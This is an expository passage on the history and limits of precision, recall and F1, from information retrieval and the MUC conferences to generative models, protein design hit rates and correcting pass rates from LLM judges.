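β says how much more the user cares about recall than about precision. More exactly, a small gain in recall is worth as much as an equal gain in precision when recall is β times precision. F1 is the case where β is 1. Filters A and B tie at that setting, but filter B scores 0.884 when β is 2 and 0.731 when β is 0.5, while filter A scores 0.80 at every setting because its precision and recall are equal. A user who knew which β to choose would therefore know which filter to choose.

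Van Rijsbergen also considered Swets's rival proposal from the 1960s to judge search systems by the curve of recall against fallout, which is the ROC curve. Robertson later connected a version of Swets's measure with the area under this curve. Van Rijsbergen found the model attractive but gave several reasons for doubting it. One was that in a large collection the number of irrelevant documents is close to the total number of documents, which is the same for every system being compared. Fallout therefore reflects little more than how many irrelevant documents each system retrieved, which precision already takes into account.

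In 1979 he justified building on precision and recall partly by convention, describing them as "the most commonly used pair" and "fairly well understood quantities".

### The Message Understanding Conferences

The F-measure became a competition score at the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), where research groups tested programs that extract facts from text. At the fourth conference, held in 1992, the 17 systems read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in forms with details such as the type of attack and its targets.

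The previous conference had reported recall and precision separately. Sundheim's *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* explains that the organisers then had no scientific grounds for saying that a system with 50% recall and 50% precision was better than one with 30% recall and 70% precision. Both systems average 50%, but F1 is 50% for the first and 42% for the second, so it gave the organisers a ranking. At the fourth conference they also introduced a test of statistical significance, to show which differences in score could easily be due to chance. Later authors adopted F1 more consistently than the significance test.

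The organisers also gave no credit for blanks that a program correctly left empty, which are the counterpart of true negatives. Chinchor and Sundheim explain in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* that immature systems often left most of the form empty and would have benefited unfairly. Counting correct blanks would have changed the rank of all 17 systems on one of the two test sets. Preventing that unfair benefit is a sensible reason to leave out true negatives when systems can score well by doing nothing, but on R-Judge the danger was a rule that flags everything.

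The same organisers soon had doubts about F. They had introduced it to rank systems, but it was replacing recall and precision as the main focus of attention. For the fifth conference, in 1993, they made an error rate the official measure and kept F unofficially, for continuity with earlier results. Their score reports gave F with β set to 0.5, 1 and 2. The two measures ranked the systems identically, though four more pairs of systems differed significantly on the error rate than on F.

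The organisers' attempt to replace F failed within five years, probably because readers wanted to compare the conferences. Chinchor's *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends* (1998), a summary of the whole series, reports the results of the fifth, sixth and seventh conferences as F scores with β set to 1.

Yet F was a poor basis for that comparison. On the main form-filling task in English, the best systems scored close to 56% at the fourth conference (on terrorism), 53% at the fifth (joint ventures), 57% at the sixth (changes of company management) and 51% at the seventh (rocket or missile launches). The later tasks may have been harder, so these scores do not show whether the programs improved. To measure progress between the third and fourth conferences, Sundheim's team had to convert the older answers to the new format and rescore them.

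### Assumptions that came along

People who build classifiers adopted the formulas from retrieval and text extraction, but classification tasks often break the assumptions behind the formulas. The clearest case is that users of a content filter can't ignore negatives the way a searcher can.

The convention also includes the weight β, but hardly anyone sets it. In the theory, β represents what a particular user wants. The MUC organisers printed three versions of the score because different applications tolerate different errors. A 2020 analysis of 2,298 benchmark data sets found a β other than 1 only once.

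Retrieval researchers also assumed that experts' judgements of relevance are good enough to serve as the standard. Van Rijsbergen accepted that users disagree about relevance, but thought the differences too small to invalidate experiments. But Saracevic reports that the first retrieval test on record, in the early 1950s, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant. Disagreement can also be large for content filters, as the results on toxic comments showed.

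Early researchers did not think precision and recall covered everything. Cleverdon's 1966 list of six measurable properties of a search system also included how much of the relevant material the collection contains, how long an answer takes, how the system presents it, and how much effort the user must make. Precision and recall were supposed to measure effectiveness, and van Rijsbergen acknowledges that a link between effectiveness and user satisfaction was an assumption.

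Information retrieval has partly moved to other measures. Powers notes that two became common through TREC, a long-running series of retrieval tests. One is based on average precision, and the other is the precision of the top R results, where R is the number of relevant documents. Both are higher for systems that rank relevant documents near the top, whereas the F1 of an unordered set does not reflect ranking.

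### What keeps the custom going

Competitions still need a winner, and there is good evidence that this shapes the choice of metric, because the MUC organisers said so. Later organisers mostly give no reason. Opitz examined 42 papers from five recent years of SemEval in which organisers describe their classification competitions. Only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric, although the most common metric, macro F1, has two formulas in use. He found a sensible argument for the choice of metric in 10.9%, a weak one in 14.3%, and no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard" in 73.8%. (The 10.9% is probably a misprint for 11.9%, since the other two groups leave five of the 42 papers.) The ratings of the arguments are his own judgement, unlike the count of formulas.

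Leaderboards also encourage people to report one number. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, analysed 32,209 results from 3,867 papers listed on Papers with Code, a website that ranked models on benchmarks. This is a picture of practice up to June 2020, before general-purpose language models dominated the field:

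| Finding | Share of benchmark data sets |
|---|---|
| Accuracy reported | 38% |
| Precision reported | 16% |
| F-measure reported | 13% |
| Only one kind of metric reported | 77.2% |
| No other kind of metric, where accuracy was reported | 83.1% |
| No other kind of metric, where the F-measure was reported | 60.9% |

Specificity appeared once, and balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation never appeared. These figures count what volunteers entered on the website, and the volunteers may have copied only the main number from a paper. They also include tasks that are not classification, such as translation. Even so, accuracy was reported more widely than F1 across machine learning as a whole, and F1 was one of several conventional metrics.

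Comparison with earlier papers is another cause with direct evidence, because the MUC organisers kept F for that reason. If the previous ten papers on a data set give only F1, a researcher with a new filter can compare it with them only on F1, unless the researcher reruns the earlier systems.

Software may also help explain the convention. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, the standard report on a classifier prints precision, recall and F1 for each label, and a classifier's built-in score is its accuracy. When Opitz came across a competition that used "balanced accuracy" without defining it, he looked up scikit-learn's formula to work out what the organisers had probably meant. Blagec and colleagues suspect that some authors call one measure "G-mean" because several libraries do. These cases suggest that libraries influence what names mean, but it is conjecture that authors would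 report different measures if the software printed different ones.

The evidence about reviewers is the weakest. Powers wrote in 2015 that it was "virtually impossible to publish" in information retrieval or language processing without the F-measure. He was an experienced researcher in the field, but he was arguing against the measure and gave no data. His claim is a plausible opinion until someone tests it, which a survey of referees' reports could do.

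### The case for a convention

The strongest argument for reporting precision, recall and F1 by convention is that it limits authors' freedom to choose a flattering metric. Of the eight summaries calculated earlier for filters A and B, A scores better on four, B scores better on three, and they tie on F1. If authors could choose a summary after seeing the results, the makers of either filter could truthfully report that theirs scored better.

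However, the protection comes from fixing the metric in advance, and any metric would do. A competition organiser who announces net benefit at a stated threshold before the entries arrive constrains the entrants as much as one who announces F1. The convention of reporting precision, recall and F1 also leaves authors free to choose the positive label, the way of averaging over labels and often the threshold. Blagec and colleagues found 63 different names for F1 on the website, which makes it harder to notice when two papers have calculated different quantities.

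A shared metric is useful when two systems are tested on the same cases with the same labels, because readers can then compare results published years apart without extra work. It is much less useful across data sets, where prevalence and difficulty change.

Precision and recall are also easy to check and to convert into other measures. If filter B's makers report a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.691 and say that the test had 1,000 harmful messages, a reader can work out that the filter caught 950 and raised 950 × (1/0.691 − 1), or 425, false alarms. Given the total of 10,000 messages, the reader can also work out the true negatives and then calculate any measure in the dispute, including the total cost for a chosen cost ratio. These calculations aren't possible from F1 alone, or if the classifier found none of the positives.

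The convention therefore does most harm when a paper reports a single F1 and nothing about the test set. Adding precision, recall and two case counts would take one line and keep results comparable with earlier ones. Researchers would still need to explain why the measure suits the task, which takes more thought and which most of the organisers Opitz examined did not do.

### Standards and law

Official documents are too recent to have caused the custom, but they may help preserve it. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines the confusion matrix, accuracy, precision, recall, specificity, F1 and the general F-measure. It also covers leakage, suitable baselines, statistical tests, and practical matters such as speed and energy use, so its scope is closer to Cleverdon's six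 properties than that of most leaderboards.

ISO/IEC does not require any of these measures. An evaluator first determines the task and then specifies metrics that suit it, and the introduction warns that accuracy alone can be inappropriate. But no heading covers the Matthews correlation, calibration or the costs of errors, so someone who chooses metrics from the table of contents will probably pick the usual ones. A note to one definition says that precision-recall curves are more suitable than ROC curves for imbalanced data. A reader could easily take this as support for the rule about areas under the curves that McDermott and colleagues rejected two years later.

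The EU's AI Act will soon make some reporting compulsory. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must declare the systems' levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify which metrics are relevant, so a provider could declare F1. However, Annex IV requires the provider to explain in the technical documentation why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

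## Generative systems and the attempts to give them precision and recall

Researchers also report precision and recall for systems that write text, make images or design molecules, although some of the four counts in the confusion matrix are then hard or impossible to obtain. For example, a summariser might read the record of a town council meeting and write a page about it for residents. That page provides none of the things an evaluator needs to fill in the matrix: cases to count, a fixed set of labels, a reference label for every case, and errors that are roughly alike.

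A generated page with ten sentences and forty facts could count as one case, ten cases or forty, and each choice gives a different confusion table.

The summariser also has no fixed set of labels to choose from. A spam filter has two, but the summariser can write more different pages than anyone could list, so nobody can sort its possible answers into right and wrong beforehand.

Two clerks writing reference summaries of the same material would choose different words and probably different items, and both summaries could be good. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that a generated item has no unique correct output to compare it with. Summaries also have no equivalent of a true negative, because a summary rightly leaves out an unlimited number of things.

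Errors vary widely in severity, and quality comes in degrees. Calling a 7 to 4 vote "close" is slightly imprecise, while writing "approved" instead of "rejected" makes the page worse than useless. A clumsy sentence lowers the quality without containing an error.

Evaluators get around these problems with rules that turn free-form output into countable items, so the score depends on the rules as well as the system.

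### Entity extraction and object detection

Two older tasks fall between classification and free generation. In entity extraction, a program marks the names of people, drugs or companies in a text. In object detection, it draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image. Both tasks have a fixed list of labels, such as "drug" or "car", but the program also chooses where each item begins and ends.

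True negatives are of little use here, as in document search. A 1,000-word document contains 500,500 stretches of consecutive words, and almost none of them are names. A 640-by-480-pixel image can contain about 24 billion different boxes. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* explains that evaluators often leave out true negatives for this reason, and *Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022) reports the argument that there are infinitely many of them.

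In digital forensics, *Leveraging reinforcement learning for an efficient windows registry analysis* also scores the evidence a program retrieves from a Windows computer against an agreed list, and treats true negatives as uninformative. It allows accuracy as a metric only where investigators have a closed list of candidate items.

F1 therefore suits these tasks. But without true negatives there is no false positive rate, so a reader cannot use Bayes' rule to predict precision where the objects are rarer. A car detector with a precision of 0.90 on city streets might have much lower precision on empty country roads. Reporting the number of false boxes per image helps, because a reader can apply that figure to similar images.

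The evaluator also needs a rule for what counts as a hit. In an example from *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025), a program marks "Bowen" where the reference entity is a longer string beginning with "Mr." This is an error if the two must match exactly, but correct if they only have to overlap. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a 2013 competition on finding drug names that used four rules side by side, which differed in whether the boundaries had to match exactly or only overlap, and in whether the label had to be right.

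Suppose a text contains ten drug names, and a program marks eight perfectly and two with a word missing. It marks nothing else.

| Treatment of the two near misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half a true positive each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Full true positives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oddly, the strict rule penalises nearly finding a name more than missing it. By the formulas in *Named Clinical Entity Recognition Benchmark* (2024), a wrongly marked entity adds one to the false positives and one to the false negatives. If the program had left the two difficult names unmarked, its precision would have been 1.00, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.89.

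The choice between exact and looser matching also affects scores on real data. *ProgGen* (2024) found that exact F1 and partial F1, which gives half credit for overlaps, differed by about 10% in specialised domains and 3% in general ones. In *FRaN-X* (2025), a system that finds entities in several languages and assigns them roles, about 15% to 25% of the matches counted only under a looser rule.

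The clinical benchmark suggests choosing the rule to suit the task. Strict matching suits the removal of personal details from medical records, where a leftover surname could identify the patient, and partial matching suits tasks where extra words don't change the meaning. Still, all of these rules treat boundary errors too similarly, since missing "the" is harmless but missing "type 2" in "type 2 diabetes" loses medical information.

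In object detection, evaluators usually decide whether a predicted box is a hit by its intersection over union with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. This is the Jaccard coefficient again, applied to pixels. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, for a value of 0.67. The predicted box is a hit at a threshold of 0.5 and a false positive at 0.75. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a second box on the same object is a false positive however well it fits.

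The rule is harsher on small objects. An error of 5 pixels leaves the overlap of the large box at 0.90 but reduces the overlap of a 10-by-10-pixel box to 0.33. Many researchers avoid choosing one cut-off by averaging the results over ten, from 0.50 to 0.95. *Small-Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images with End-to-End Edge-Enhanced GAN* (2020) notes that this gives ten precision values for one detector, even with the confidence threshold fixed.

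### Matching words: BLEU and ROUGE

An evaluator can score free text by comparing its words with those of a reference text. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced for machine translation in 2002, is based on precision. It measures the share of word sequences in the system's text that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the the the the" gains little. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference.

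BLEU's designers left out recall because they wanted to allow several reference translations, and a translation containing every word from all of them would be bad. A brevity penalty takes recall's place by discouraging systems from outputting only the few words most likely to be correct.

ROUGE, which followed in 2004 for summaries, usually measures recall. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's text, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE also has a precision version, and Blagec and colleagues found that papers often don't state which version, or even which variant of ROUGE, they used.

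Suppose the clerk's reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library." Here are the scores of three possible summaries:

| Summary | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plan to close the library. | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The plan to close the library. | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Councillors voted against shutting the library. | 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The false summary scores highest on all three measures, and the only summary that correctly reports the decision scores lowest. The correct summary has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. More references would help a little, but a clerk could not list every acceptable wording.

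The example makes BLEU look worse than it is, because BLEU was designed for whole collections of text, where accidents of wording partly average out. It worked reasonably well when translation programs were poor and the better ones produced visibly more of the right phrases. It is much less useful for comparing fluent systems, which differ more in factual accuracy than in whether they use the expected words.

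By June 2020, BLEU was the most common metric specific to language tasks in the results that Blagec and colleagues analysed. It was reported alone in 80.2% of cases, while ROUGE was reported alone in only 9 of 24. Researchers used BLEU for question answering and summarisation as well as translation, its original purpose. Since then, translation researchers have increasingly used metrics trained on human ratings, and people who evaluate chatbots mostly ask humans or other language models to judge the answers. Researchers now use BLEU and ROUGE mainly as supplementary scores that are quick to compute and allow comparison with older papers.

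### Counting supported claims

An evaluator can assess a text's factual accuracy by splitting it into claims and checking each one. Min and colleagues did this in 2023 for biographies written by language models. Their measure, FActScore, is the share of short factual statements that Wikipedia supports, so it is a precision computed over claims.

The precision of a generated text depends on how the evaluator splits it into claims. Suppose a summariser writes, "On Tuesday the council voted 7 to 4 to keep the library open," but the vote was on Wednesday. An evaluator who treats the sentence as one claim marks it false, so its precision is 0. An evaluator who splits it into four claims (there was a vote, it was on Tuesday, it went 7 to 4, the library stays open) marks only the day false, so its precision is 0.75.

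A system can also get perfect precision by writing very little. "The council met" is a well-supported summary of any council meeting.

Recall would catch this, but it requires a list of what the summary should have said. Suppose a clerk lists 30 points from the meeting. The summary makes 20 claims, 18 of which the record supports, and covers 12 of the clerk's points, so its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.40. If a stricter clerk listed only the 15 most important points and the summary covered 10 of them, its recall would be 0.67. Recall also counts the rejected closure and the approval of last month's minutes equally, unless the clerk weights the points.

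A classifier's precision and recall share one count of true positives, but here precision uses 18 supported claims and recall uses 12 covered points. The counts can differ because some supported claims are about things the clerk didn't list, and one claim can cover two points. The harmonic mean can still be calculated, and is 0.55, but it doesn't come from a single confusion matrix, so the formula 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) doesn't apply.

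For open questions, such as a request to explain everything about a famous building, no one can write a complete list. Wei and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They replaced the list with a number K, the number of supported facts that a user would want:

recall at K = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1.

"Long-form factuality in large language models" scores answers with F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, where recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The paper uses K = 64, the median number of facts in the models' answers, and K = 178, the largest number. Suppose one answer contains 60 claims, of which 54 are supported, and another contains 200, of which 140 are supported. The first scores higher at K = 64 (0.87 against 0.82), and the second scores higher at K = 178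 (0.74 against 0.45).

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall at 64 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| F1@64 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall at 178 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| F1@178 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The short answer scores higher if the user wants 64 facts, and the long one if the user wants 178. K is therefore an assumption about the user, much like the weight β in van Rijsbergen's measure, though at least an explicit one. But recall at K measures only the quantity of true statements, not their relevance, so at K = 64 an answer with 64 true statements about the library's opening hours would have full recall as an account of the council meeting.

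AI agents now write research reports by searching the web for many minutes, and the references in these reports are again a list that can be scored. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asks an agent to write a report on the same topic as a published survey article, then computes precision and recall by comparing the agent's references with the survey's.

Suppose a survey cites 150 papers and an agent's report cites 20, of which 8 are on the survey's list. The report's precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.05. Because it cites only 20 papers, its recall could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if all of them had matched. The other 12 papers may be good ones that the survey missed or that appeared after it was finished, so the low precision is weak evidence that the agent chose badly. The low recall is better evidence that the report would not replace the survey, but that doesn't make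 it a bad report.

Language models usually do the splitting and checking in such tests, and their own errors enter the score.

### Realism and variety in images

A generated image contains no claims to check, so in 2018 Sajjadi and colleagues proposed comparing a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Here, precision describes realism, or how much of what the system generates could have come from the real collection. Recall describes variety, or how much of the real collection the system can generate.

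Suppose the real collection consists of 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% horses, and a generator produces 60% normal dogs, 30% cats and 10% dogs with six legs. Ninety per cent of its images are of kinds that occur in the real collection, so its precision is 0.90. It produces no horses, so its recall is 0.80.

These figures ignore proportions. If the real collection is half dogs and half cats, a generator that draws 99% dogs and 1% cats has a precision and a recall of 1, since every kind of image appears in both collections. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore defined a curve. In Sykes and colleagues' restatement, a pair (α, β) of precision and recall is attainable if there is some distribution μ such that

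Q ≥ αμ and P ≥ βμ,

where P is the distribution of real images and Q that of generated ones. In other words, a fraction α of the generated images and a fraction β of the real ones must have the same make-up. The curve consists of the best such pairs. For the generator that draws almost only dogs, precision can be 1 with a recall of only 0.505, recall can be 1 with a precision of only 0.02, and the two are equal at 0.51.

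At that middle point, where precision and recall are the same, both equal the false positive rate plus the miss rate of the best possible classifier for telling generated images from real ones. This sum is one minus the classifier's informedness. Here, the best classifier would call every dog generated and every cat real. It would be wrong about 50% of the real images and 1% of the generated ones, so precision and recall are both 0.51. They reach 1 only if no classifier can do better than chance.

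Nobody knows the true distributions of photographs, however, and most researchers prefer two numbers to a curve. The usual method today, from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), estimates the two extreme values with nearest neighbours. It works as follows:

1. A neural network trained for some other purpose turns each image into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where similar images should be close together.
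2. The evaluator draws a ball around every real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball.
4. For recall, the evaluator draws the balls around the generated images and counts the share of real images that fall inside one.

An example with one dimension and k = 1 shows how this can fail. If the real images are at 0, 1 and 2, each ball has a radius of 1, and together they cover −1 to 3. Of four generated images at 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 14, two fall inside, so precision is 0.50. Adding an outlying real image at 10 changes this. Its nearest neighbour is at 2, so its ball has a radius of 8 and covers 2 to 18. All four generated images now fall inside a ball and precision is 1.00, although the generator hasn't changed and the image at 14 resembles no real image.

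### Sanity checks on the distributional measures

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested this method and five later pairs of measures on simple artificial distributions where the right behaviour is clear. In one check they added an outlier, as in the example above. In others they removed some of the groups in the data, or made the real and generated data differ greatly in one respect out of many. They wrote a pass criterion for each check that a program could apply.

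Fourteen of the checks tested whether a measure behaves broadly as it should. Nearest-neighbour precision passed 8 of them and the corresponding recall passed 5. The best of the six precision-type measures passed 9, and the best of the six recall-type measures passed 7. All twelve missed a large difference in one dimension out of many, probably because the method adds up distances over all dimensions, so the identical ones obscure the one that differs.

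A separate set of 13 checks tested whether scores come close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. The nearest-neighbour precision passed two of them. One of the newer measures, density, should be about 1 for a perfect generator but reached about 200 in some settings. Another peaked at about 0.5 for data with 64 dimensions, although 0.5 indicated poor data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good, only (with care) which of several generators is better. All of them also changed with the size of the real data set, and many still did at around 10,000 items.

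Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that toy distributions are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is mostly convincing, but a simple test can be unusually hard, and no one knows how often real images resemble the spheres and cubes they used. They also grant that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know which failures matter for their data. For example, someone generating artificial patient records might care a lot that all twelve measures failed to distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, while someone generating landscapes would not.

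Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, found similar problems with real images. They made distorted copies of 5,000 photographs by adding noise at six levels. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every level, although the images got visibly worse. The test somewhat favours the copies, since each had to stay close only to its own original, which was in the reference set. But a generator that has memorised its training images and reproduces them badly is in the same situation.

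Precision depends heavily on k. For one generator, iMF-XL/2, it was 0.52 with k = 1, 0.78 with k = 3, 0.95 with k = 10 and 0.99 with k = 100. When Vashist and colleagues used a fresh set of real photographs as the "generated" images with k = 1, precision was 0.51 and recall 0.52. A perfect generator would therefore score about one half on both measures at k = 1, and iMF-XL/2 is level with real photographs on precision. Its score of 0.52 does not mean that nearly half of its images look wrong.

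Their main comparison covers dozens of models that generate images for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 100,000 images from each model. The table shows five of them. FID, the most popular single-number score, compares the averages and spreads of the two sets of points. The last column shows a measure proposed by Vashist and colleagues, the average distance from a generated image to its nearest real one. Lower is better for both.

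| Model | Precision | Recall | FID | Distance to real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.12 | 0.06 | 6.67 | 81.8 |
| Drifting-B | 0.11 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 71.0 |
| Drifting-L | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 69.0 |
| IMM, one step | 0.09 | 0.38 | 8.11 | 80.5 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.92 | 58.0 |

BigGAN is by far the oldest of the five, yet its precision is level with that of the two Drifting models, which do far better on every other measure. IMM builds an image in one or more steps, and its one-step version has higher recall than DiT-XL/2 but does worse on every other measure. A blurry or scattered generator can get high recall because its points are far apart, which makes the balls around them large.

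This evidence compares automatic measures only with one another, and a ranking by human viewers would be stronger evidence. Recall measures variety, FID mixes variety with realism, and apart from precision, the only measure in the table of realism alone is the one Vashist and colleagues propose. Precision still has some use, since it puts DiT-XL/2 well ahead of the rest and FID does not. But a gap in precision of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models is very weak evidence of which one makes more realistic pictures.

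Recall can also be too high because one generated image may match many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) corrects this by pairing each generated image with at most one real image. In one test on artificial data with seven groups, the generator gradually moved its samples from six groups into the seventh, so the correct coverage fell from 1 to 1/7. The nearest-neighbour recall was off by 0.206 on average, and the paired version by 0.019. Pairing makes the score sensitive to proportions, which the two extreme values do not reflect.

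### Hit rates in protein design

Some generated items can be tested physically. In OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), a language model designed small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. A laboratory made the designs and measured whether they attached. The share that did, the hit rate, is a true precision whose reference labels come from an experiment instead of annotators.

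According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, 35 of 322 protein designs bound to their targets, a precision of 10.9%. The Wilson interval is 8% to 15%, which is too narrow because designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The five targets had 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 hits, so more than half came from one target. A different choice of targets could easily have doubled or halved the rate.

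The 10.9% is the combined result of a language model and specialised models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The report compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison would be fair only if both had used the same targets, laboratory test and method of choosing candidates.

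Recall cannot be measured for the generator, because its denominator is the number of designs that would have worked, including those nobody proposed. A protein of 60 amino acids has about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences, and no laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Testing a random sample of the candidates that the specialised models rejected would give an estimate of how many would have worked. That would make it possible to estimate recall for the selection step, because the rejected candidates form a finite list, but not for the generator.

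Hit rates are hard to compare across tasks without recall or an estimate of how common working designs are. In the same announcement, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments (70%) attached to their target. This rate was six times the earlier one because the task was much easier. The system started from antibody fragments that already worked and changed only the loops that touch the target.

A user might care more about how many targets the system can handle, and targets can be listed. Anthropic had two of its Claude models run design campaigns against 16 proteins, with 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign and no human input into the design decisions. The laboratory adaptyvbio found that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. That share, 0.93, is the closest thing to recall in these experiments,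 though it depends on which targets the researchers chose and how many designs they tested for each.

The two figures can be very different. If every design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, at least one of 30 designs would work 97% of the time. But if OpenAI's 322 designs were spread evenly over the five targets, the hardest target had a hit rate of about 1.6%, and at least one of 30 designs for it would work only about 38% of the time. The overall 10.9% would be of little use to a chemist who needs one protein for that target.

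## Judging generated output with a second classifier

A laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target, but most generated output has no such test. Instead, evaluators usually have a person or a language model, called an LLM judge, read each output and mark it pass or fail. Pass and fail are a fixed set of labels, so the judge is a classifier with its own confusion matrix.

Suppose a program that summarises council meetings writes 1,000 summaries, of which 600 are good. The judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

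| | Good summary | Bad summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Judge fails | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge's recall is 0.90, its specificity 0.80 and its F1 0.89. These figures describe the judge. The bottom row shows the summariser's quality, 600 good summaries out of 1,000. An evaluator normally can't see that row without having people check every summary, and instead sees the right-hand column, which shows that the judge passed 62% of the summaries.

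If a second summariser writes 800 good summaries, the judge passes 720 of them and 40 bad ones, for a pass rate of 76%. The measured gap between the two summarisers is then 14 points, although the true gap is 20. The judge's F1 rises to 0.92 because good summaries are more common, even though the judge is the same.

In general,

measured pass rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

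This judge would pass 20% of a summariser's outputs if none were good, and only 90% if all were good. The pass rate therefore overstates the true share of good summaries when that share is below two thirds and understates it when it is above. The pass rate supports a claim about the summariser only together with evidence about the judge's errors.

### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

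true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

This is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 for the first summariser and 0.56/0.70 = 0.80 for the second. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The denominator is the judge's informedness. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that it must not be zero. A judge that passes half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones gives every generator a 50% pass rate, and no formula can recover the differences between generators. An informedness of 0.1 is nearly as bad, because dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by ten.

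The formula also needs the judge's true recall and specificity. Evaluators estimate these by having people label a sample of outputs, so the human labels become the standard. Where careful people disagree, the corrected rate depends on the rule used to settle the disagreement.

Finally, the judge must make errors at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good outputs differs between the two, although several rival corrections become biased. But if a new summariser makes subtler mistakes, such as a wrong vote count instead of a wrong decision, the judge will probably miss more of them, and the specificity measured on the labelled sample will no longer apply.

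Correction also increases the standard error of the estimate. Suppose people label 200 random summaries from the first summariser and the judge reads another 1,000. The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human labels alone, so the judge makes the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None of the seven judges they tested gave a corrected estimate with lower variance than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

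A method called PPI++ gets a more precise estimate from the same labels. It starts with the share of good outputs in the human-labelled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the large set and its pass rate on that sample. In the example, this lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points, which would otherwise take roughly 340 human labels. The labelled outputs must come from the summariser under evaluation, so each new system needs its own labelled sample.

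### Comparing two systems

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, it shrinks the gap between them but does not reverse it, apart from chance. Different error rates can reverse it. Suppose a third summariser writes only 55% good summaries, but so confidently that the judge passes 35% of its bad ones. Its pass rate is 65%, ahead of the better summariser's 62%. Correcting both pass rates with the error rates measured on the first summariser widens the third's lead, to 65% against 60%. As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out for LLM judges, a larger test does not remove this kind of bias.

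Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. He had LLM judges mark answers to biology exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions have known answers, so he could compare each estimate with the truth. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
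|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
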